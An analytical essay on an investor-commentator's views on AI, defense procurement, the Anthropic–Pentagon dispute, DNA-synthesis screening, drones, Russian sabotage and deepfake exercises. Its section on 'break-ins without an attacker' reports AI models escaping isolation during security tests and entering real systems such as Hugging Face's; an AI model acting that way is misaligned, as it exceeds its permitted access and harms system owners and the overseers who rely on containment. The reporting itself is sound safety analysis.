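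Dunnmon wanted America to lead in both open and closed AI models, and expected the closed ones to stay some months ahead. Crichton summed up his position more strongly, as "Open is going to win in AI". Dunnmon proposed giving researchers more computing power, testing new models systematically, and counting a company's contributions to open software in its favor in antitrust cases. He also suggested that American developers keep a strong model in reserve and release it whenever a Chinese company put out a slightly weaker one. He said the government should get a secure section for classified work if it backed Stargate. He thought that $10 billion, a fiftieth of Stargate's budget, would achieve a lot if spent on open AI.

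Crichton said that Lux discussed the question of Stargate every week and that "the answer is we don't know". He expected mathematical advances to make AI a hundred times more efficient, which would leave more computing power than anyone needed until people found new uses for it. He compared the data centers with the fiber-optic cables that companies laid during the dot-com boom. Many of those companies went bankrupt, Google bought their fiber cheaply, and the savings helped YouTube survive. He said the country could likewise gain from Stargate even if it failed, but that you wouldn't want to be one of the venture capitalists funding it.

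Crichton distinguished the country's interests from those of its investors, which he had not done in his writing on defense exits. But fiber laid in 2000 was still useful ten years later, while an AI chip can be out of date within a few years. Someone who bought a failed data center would get a valuable building and power connection, along with a lot of aging equipment. Crichton also wrongly named Saudi Arabia as a source of Stargate's money. The Gulf investor in the announcement was MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund.

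Crichton was more confident in his view of export controls. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that make the most advanced chips, and the West limits China's access to them. Crichton called these limits "a fake dam" that China would find a way around. He was also relieved that Washington hadn't built its AI rules around three American companies before DeepSeek appeared. A senator who knew the subject well had told Lux privately that AI was changing too fast to have an opinion on. Both Crichton and Dunnmon thought officials should first get better information from the companies, which shows that the government relies on the companies to understand their industry.

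Lux has invested in Hugging Face, so it gains if openness wins, and Crichton mentioned during the episode that Lux had also invested in some of the newer model makers. Dunnmon's argument about chips doesn't depend on Lux's investments, and later events have supported its first step. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from more than a year. It also reports that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese.

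According to *American AI May Not Survive Chinese* (Francis, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 that summer, an open-weight model that scored about as well on benchmarks as Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic had resumed selling Fable only a week earlier, after the American government restricted it. Customers who had just lost access to a closed model had a reason to want an open-weight one, which nobody could take away. In January 2024 Crichton had called the advantages of America's AI companies "all but insurmountable", which now looks too confident.

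### "No Man's Land"

Crichton designed Lux Capital's *No Man's Land*, a game about what happens when a government hands its work to such companies. It began in a conversation with Beth Kroman, an adviser to Michael Bloomberg, who then chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board. They wanted to bring together military officers, elected officials and technology executives. The group first played the game in February 2024.

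The game begins after Chuck Branner, a television comedian, has won the presidency on a "Singularity Pledge" to replace every federal worker with AI within four years. "The last job in government will be the president," he promises, "and I will fire myself!" He also has to revive a weak economy and protect the country, or voters will remove him before he can carry out the pledge. The comedian Jared Logan played Branner. The eight players take the other parts.

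| Character | Position | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Mayfield | Chief executive, Awesome.Ai | Teenage founder with a viral product and a following among young developers |
| Williamson | Chief executive, BoldPrecision | Sells AI to businesses; entered the market first, perhaps too early |
| Davenport | Chief executive, Caliber | Former professor who has hired exceptional engineers but still needs a profit |
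| Hester | Chief executive, DarkLark | Builds for defense first and knows how to sell to the government, but AI is expensive |
| Gordon | Chief executive, EagerSource | Open-source campaigner whom prosecutors once charged for reporting a bank's security flaw |
| Miller | Congressional liaison | Protects Congress's power from the president |
| Abrams | Budget director | Manages $6.1 trillion and is loyal to the pledge |
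| Blackburn | Defense official | Weighs the president's popularity against threats to the country |

The companies need money to develop their AI and can seek it from investors, commercial customers or the government. Crichton built a venture capital economy into the game for this purpose. The government players can offer public money and political support, and they need AI that can do the work of the people Branner fires. Each chief executive must decide how much to spend on safety rather than new abilities, whether to share the technology or keep it private, and whether to cooperate with competitors.

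Lux's introduction to the game gives no common scoring rule, and the characters want different things. Davenport needs a profitable company, Abrams wants the pledge carried out, and Miller wants Congress to regain its authority. Success for Abrams could therefore be a defeat for Miller. The 2025 session with Space Force officials had the same mix of roles and was probably a version of this game.

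The setup implies that a government can lose the ability to judge what it buys. Each worker Branner fires makes him more dependent on the companies and leaves him fewer people who could tell him whether their products work. The companies need him less than he needs them, since even for DarkLark, the defense specialist, "the money's in the private sector". His protections are that five companies can compete for his business and that EagerSource may offer software the government can run itself. Crichton may not have intended all of this, but it follows from the roles he wrote.

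He later wrote that Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal jobs in 2025, had arrived with "that very same aim". The comparison gives the game too much credit, because Musk's team wanted a much smaller workforce rather than an empty government.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A real conflict over privately owned AI broke out in early 2026. Crichton has made no known public comment on it, so applying his ideas to it tests his case for closer ties but does not show what he thinks of the conflict.

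Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Wildeford writes in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that its model Claude was the only frontier AI system known to run on the department's classified networks. Then the Pentagon required AI companies to renegotiate their contracts. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk* recounts that Anthropic insisted that nobody use Claude to surveil American citizens or operate fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it didn't intend to do either, but would accept no limits except those in American law.

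Anthropic wanted safeguards against what *Is Claude Too Woke For War?* (Uren, 2026) describes as accidental or malicious use. The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Wildeford thinks that principle is legitimate but the way the Pentagon enforced it was terrible. Hegseth threatened either to cancel the contract and declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first two imply that the military can do without Claude and the third implies that Claude is essential.

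On March 4 the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) calls this unprecedented for an American company. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

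Anthropic and the Pentagon were already working together on some of the department's most sensitive networks, so Crichton's 2023 diagnosis that engineers and the Pentagon don't trust each other enough to work together doesn't fit this case well. The two fell out over who sets the limits on Claude's use, and closer ties made that question more urgent. Better relations might have helped them talk, but they also needed to agree on a rule before the military came to rely on Claude.

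His preference for many suppliers holds up better, at least for the Pentagon. It reached agreements for "any lawful use" with xAI, OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and a startup called Reflection AI, according to a news report quoted by Currier (2026). With that many alternatives, no single company can impose its own conditions on the military. Any limits beyond current law would then have to come from Congress. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy describes Congress as largely absent from the dispute.

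The ruling also strengthens the argument for open models. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, but any company that updates and controls a closed model has some of that ability. The Pentagon could avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer couldn't change it or switch it off. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* suggests that the dispute could be a turning point for such models. The Pentagon would be very unlikely to choose Kimi K3 for classified work, however well it scored, so it would need a strong American alternative of the kind Dunnmon wanted the government to encourage.

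## Technologies that also arm attackers

If the Pentagon can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission, so can everyone else. Crichton has often discussed this harmful side of dual use, usually starting from cost. A technology that helps doctors or soldiers may also become cheap enough for a few people to do damage that once took a government. In March 2025, on Lux Capital's *You can cause a lot of havoc with a cell phone*, he gave the example of a bioweapon that needs only a small room and a few chemicals, where it once needed a multimillion-dollar laboratory.

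### DNA made to order

Crichton set out his view of such weapons in a solo 2023 episode, Lux Capital's *AI, Bioweapons, and the Future of Warfare*. He was responding to an experiment by the biologist Fabio Urbina and colleagues. Drug developers use AI to predict which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them. Urbina's team instead used a model to find toxic ones. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it rated deadlier.

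Crichton wasn't impressed by the ratings. He said a few grains of VX already kill a person, so a poison that needs only one grain is hardly a major advance. He worried more about production, because inspectors look for the factories, equipment and ingredients they know, and AI might find unfamiliar ways to make the same poison. He says he also wrote a reply to Urbina's paper and then briefed the Senate on it.

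His argument is good for nerve agents but weaker for viruses. He extended it to viruses by quoting a former presidential adviser, who told him that Mother Nature makes terrifying bioweapons without any help. But the harm a virus does depends on how easily it spreads, how many people are immune, and how many of the infected it kills. A virus could be worse than either Ebola or COVID-19. Ebola kills roughly half the people it infects, but it spreads mainly through body fluids, so its outbreaks have stayed far smaller than COVID-19's.

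Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist, rejected the same argument in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, though he wasn't replying to Crichton. "We can do worse than nature," he said, just as engineers make materials stronger than any natural one. His interviewer, Wiblin, mentions in his summary that scientists used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, and that many worked when built. Those viruses are far simpler than the ones that infect people, and they weren't weapons. But the experiment makes it hard to be sure, as Crichton was in 2023, that AI will only make biological weapons easier to produce.

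In spring 2024, Crichton discussed defenses against bioweapons with Kevin Flyangolts, the founder of Aclid, on Lux Capital's *The nightmare specter of designer bioweapons*. He said that companies that make DNA to order used to have few customers and know them, but tens of thousands of people now have a legitimate reason to buy. He compared the manufacturer to a 3D printer, which can make gun parts with no information about their purpose.

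Flyangolts said a manufacturer may receive little more than a name, a shipping address and the sequence. Aclid's software compares the sequence with those of known toxins and viruses. It also uses AI to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do, since a customer could alter a dangerous one until it no longer matched. When an order looks suspicious, Aclid asks about the customer's laboratory and safety paperwork. Most flagged customers may well be harmless, as most customers flagged by banks are. Crichton recalled that his husband once set off a sanctions check by typing "Cuba" into a payment app after selling a friend a board game of that name.

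Flyangolts said the weak point was a lack of authority. Many of the big manufacturers had agreed to screen orders, but they had no common standard for what a customer must prove and no law to cite when they refused a sale. Someone could also split an order among several companies that don't share information, so he wanted a nonprofit or a government agency to collect their reports. He sells screening and would gain business from a legal requirement, but his argument doesn't depend on that, because a manufacturer that screens carefully will lose sales to one that doesn't. Crichton agreed that somebody had to combine the reports, and thought the rules against financial crime were a good model.

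They differed on how much had changed. Crichton said that cheaper DNA makes dangerous viruses easier to build but doesn't fundamentally change the threat, since terrible viruses already existed and people with enough money could already build them. But the price matters a great deal because it affects how many people can build one. Suppose one in 100,000 people who could build a dangerous virus would ever try. If 1,000 people have the ability, an attempt is unlikely, but if a million have it, about ten will try, even though the worst available virus is no worse than before.

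He also argued that a virus makes a poor weapon because it can infect the attacker's own side. That should deter a government, though perhaps not a cult whose members want to die. Flyangolts added that toxins don't spread, so a killer can aim one at a single person. He also said that synthetic DNA is a harder-to-trace way to get them.

Crichton worried most about how people would respond to the risk. A policymaker had told him the government should simply shut down AI research in biology, and he thought this would remove the risk but also prevent new treatments. Lux has a financial interest in this research, since it employs a dedicated biology investor. Flyangolts agreed with him completely and wanted safeguards so the research could continue.

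### Drones in terrorists' hands

Colin Clarke, a terrorism researcher at the Soufan Group, said on the March 2025 episode that terrorists adopt new technology early because they are weak and need shortcuts. The Islamic State's Afghan branch was already using AI-generated newsreaders to put out propaganda in several languages, which freed its members to plan attacks. A lone attacker could buy a cheap drone and learn to fly it from hobbyists online. Clarke expected AI to let such attackers control swarms of drones.

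Crichton asked who was ahead in this arms race and mentioned counter-drone systems as one government response. Clarke said attackers are always ahead because they don't have to follow rules. He wanted more money and thought to go into anticipating misuse, but many of the best counterterrorism analysts had moved on to studying China. He said technology companies do just enough to avoid government pressure.

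Lux can also profit from counter-drone systems, since Anduril sells them. These systems may help least where Clarke's lone attacker would strike. *From the Editors*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, introduces work by David Hambling, who found no good single defense against drones even on the battlefield. Hambling thinks the problem is harder in peacetime, when fewer people are ready and the law may forbid them to engage a drone.

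Crichton's colleague Laurence Pevsner then asked why, if all this is so easy, there aren't more attacks. Clarke talked about grievances, ideology and mental illness but never quite answered, though his reply suggests that cost doesn't deter most people. Pevsner cited as an example of new technology the Meta smart glasses owned by the man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, but the attacker killed his victims with a pickup truck.

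### Sabotage as gig work

Russia has made sabotage cheaper with very little new technology. Russian handlers now advertise jobs on the messaging app Telegram, amateurs bid for them, and the winner gets a few hundred dollars in cryptocurrency for setting a building on fire. Richterova, a historian of intelligence at King's College London, and three co-authors described the method in the RUSI Journal, and Crichton interviewed her in late 2024 for Lux Capital's *How Russia is bringing the cost of global sabotage to zero*. In Czech archives she had found about a dozen sabotage operations that Czechoslovakia had planned in detail by the mid-1960s, with advice from the KGB, but she had no good evidence that anyone carried them out.

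KCSI's *A new era of Russian sabotage* attributes the change to communications technology and to the West's expulsion of Russian intelligence officers, and does not list AI as a cause. Russia had lost many of the people who used to run such operations and found it could manage without them.

Crichton compared this to Uber, where a platform had also made prices collapse. The comparison is only partly right, because Uber's low early fares depended heavily on investors' subsidies, while Russia saves money by not training its recruits and gets poor work as a result. Richterova mentioned a man from Latin America who knew little about Prague and tried to burn buses there. Police have arrested many recruits, but she thought Moscow hardly cared, since even a bungled fire spreads fear and takes up investigators' time.

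Crichton doubted that an American agency would ever give up so much control. Richterova asked whether an agency would still be so cautious in a war it had expected to win within a week. Crichton asked how the West could change Russia's calculation of risk. She didn't know, and could list only partial measures, such as new sabotage laws, more counterintelligence and NATO channels for sharing information.

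*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, based on a November 2025 workshop in Warsaw, later suggested using payments to trace the organizers. But Kinga Redlowska, quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), warns that money moves through cryptocurrency much faster than legal requests move between countries.

### A game about deepfakes

Crichton designed Lux Capital's *DeepFaked and DeepSixed*, a game about threats to an American presidential election, including AI-made videos of things that never happened. Up to 54 players meet in an imaginary White House center for sharing intelligence. Each gets a role and some information that nobody else has. The roles include 31 federal officials, 16 representatives of technology, telecom and media companies such as "WeTube" and "WhutsUpp", and seven people from election bodies and civil society.

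The game has two rounds, one before Election Day and one during and after the vote. Players walk around comparing clues, and when several seem to fit together, they report a threat to the center's director. The team gains points for reporting real threats and loses points for false ones. Players therefore must decide whether a clue is worth sharing, whom to trust with it, and when the evidence is good enough to report.

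About 100 people played the scenario in New York and Washington just before the 2024 election. In his Lux Capital essay *Introducing our new scenario, DeepFaked and DeepSixed*, Crichton reported that New York scored 10.5 and Washington 5.5. He thought the New Yorkers, mostly from technology and finance, did better because some of them worked to connect other people's clues. In Washington, some players decided that their own clue was unimportant and didn't share it. His explanation is plausible, but one session in each city isn't enough to confirm it.

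He drew three policy conclusions. Companies need to be more involved in protecting elections. Counties need extra help every four years, because they can't keep a full security staff for such a rare event. And the country should have a reserve force of cybersecurity specialists and send most of them to the swing counties likely to decide the result. These are sensible ways to help the defenders, but none restricts the companies whose tools make the fakes. Lux has invested in Runway, which makes AI video tools.

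Nobody in the game plays Russia or a criminal gang, so the attackers can't change their plans when the players catch on. Senator Mark Warner, who played a comedian in the Washington session, has since gone further than Crichton's essay did. His office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) calls for transparency and enforcement by the companies themselves. Warner wrote to 17 of them that March. He conceded that Russian manipulation had made no noticeable difference to the results in 2024, MeriTalk reported, but said that generative AI had improved enormously since.

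### What he says about AI safety

Crichton's clearest remarks on AI safety come from July 2025, on Lux Capital's *Finding a Third Way on the AI singularity*. His guest, Mike Sexton of the centrist Democratic think tank Third Way, opposed any pause in AI development. Sexton wanted rules only for harms that had already appeared, such as deepfake pornography, and thought fears of catastrophe had faded because open models had come out without causing one.

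Crichton was more cautious. He recalled that extinction risk was a big subject in Congress two or three years earlier but then lost influence, partly because industry lobbied against basing policy on the worst case, and partly because nothing terrible happened. But he said, "I still think these existential risks still exist." He said he was sensitive to the idea of superintelligence but didn't have "a deep belief" in it. He also said there had been a few examples of AI "emerging out of its shell" to affect the world outside the computer, and that robots would make the concern more serious. He then mentioned Physical Intelligence, the robotics company in Lux's portfolio.

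Crichton accepts that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and he takes the idea of AI escaping its bounds seriously. He gave no probability or date and proposed nothing to reduce the danger. Sexton, not Crichton, holds the view that the fear is out of date.

Jacob Ward, a technology journalist Crichton interviewed that December, has worries that also shouldn't be attributed to Crichton. Metacast's *Why AI safety is like a bolt in a croissant* (2025) summarizes Ward's case. Ward thinks AI companies release products and fix them later, as software engineers tend to do, when they need to think like hardware engineers, who know that a flaw gets worse as they make more copies.

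Crichton has said less about regulation. At the end of 2023 he wrote in Lux Capital's episode notes that governments were moving quickly to regulate AI but that progress was "unabated and unstoppable". We can't tell from that prediction which rules he would support. His other remarks suggest he prefers checks at the point where harm occurs, such as when someone orders DNA, to limits on the research itself.

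### Break-ins without an attacker

All four of Crichton's cases involve someone who wants to do harm, but in 2026 AI agents caused harm without anyone intending it. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall describes how OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test in July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. (Lux is an investor in Hugging Face.) Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also entered real systems during tests. It first called these incidents mainly operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it emphasized the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness more.

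Checking customers, as Aclid does, wouldn't have prevented this, because the developers were running their own models for a legitimate purpose. They needed stronger isolation, and models that stop when they reach something they shouldn't touch. The incidents also count against Sexton's timetable. He had wanted to deal with existing harms first and leave hypothetical dangers for later, but this danger became an existing harm in about a year.

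Crichton's focus on security holds up better than his focus on attackers. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the break-ins had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. A well-defended network is harder for both criminals and stray agents to enter. But defenders learned their methods against people, who need sleep, while thousands of agents can work together without it. Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and someone who accepts that figure will want more than good network security.

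### Faster adoption and fewer misuses

Crichton wants the military to adopt new technology faster, and some of his ideas would also make misuse harder. The best example is the cyber defenses he wants schools and armies to share. His election reserve would also help, as would a body that collects reports of suspicious DNA orders, which could watch for patterns while researchers kept ordering. Buying software that suppliers can patch at any time would let them close a security hole within hours, but an updated AI model may behave differently from the one the Pentagon tested, so the Pentagon would have to keep testing.

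Cheap drones probably don't create much of a trade-off between the two aims, because terrorists can already buy a consumer drone, whatever the Pentagon does. They can't easily buy good military software for controlling a swarm, so the government has more reason to guard the software than the drones.

Crichton told Sexton that open-weight models are "anathema to almost all security objectives" of the Pentagon and the National Security Council, yet he wanted both parties to keep supporting them. He dismissed the compromise of opening models only to approved American scientists, since anyone can copy a model once it is out. He is right about copying, but it also means that nobody can screen the users or recall the model after discovering that it helps people make weapons. His case for openness therefore depends on developers testing for such dangers before release.

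Crichton also told Sexton that at a military base in the South, half of the generals and admirals in the room raised their hands when asked if they used ChatGPT at work. The Pentagon hadn't approved it, and Crichton suspected that some of this use was illegal. He told the story to show how quickly people take up AI. It also shows that when official buying is slow, officers can adopt AI anyway, without the safeguards that an approved version could have given them.
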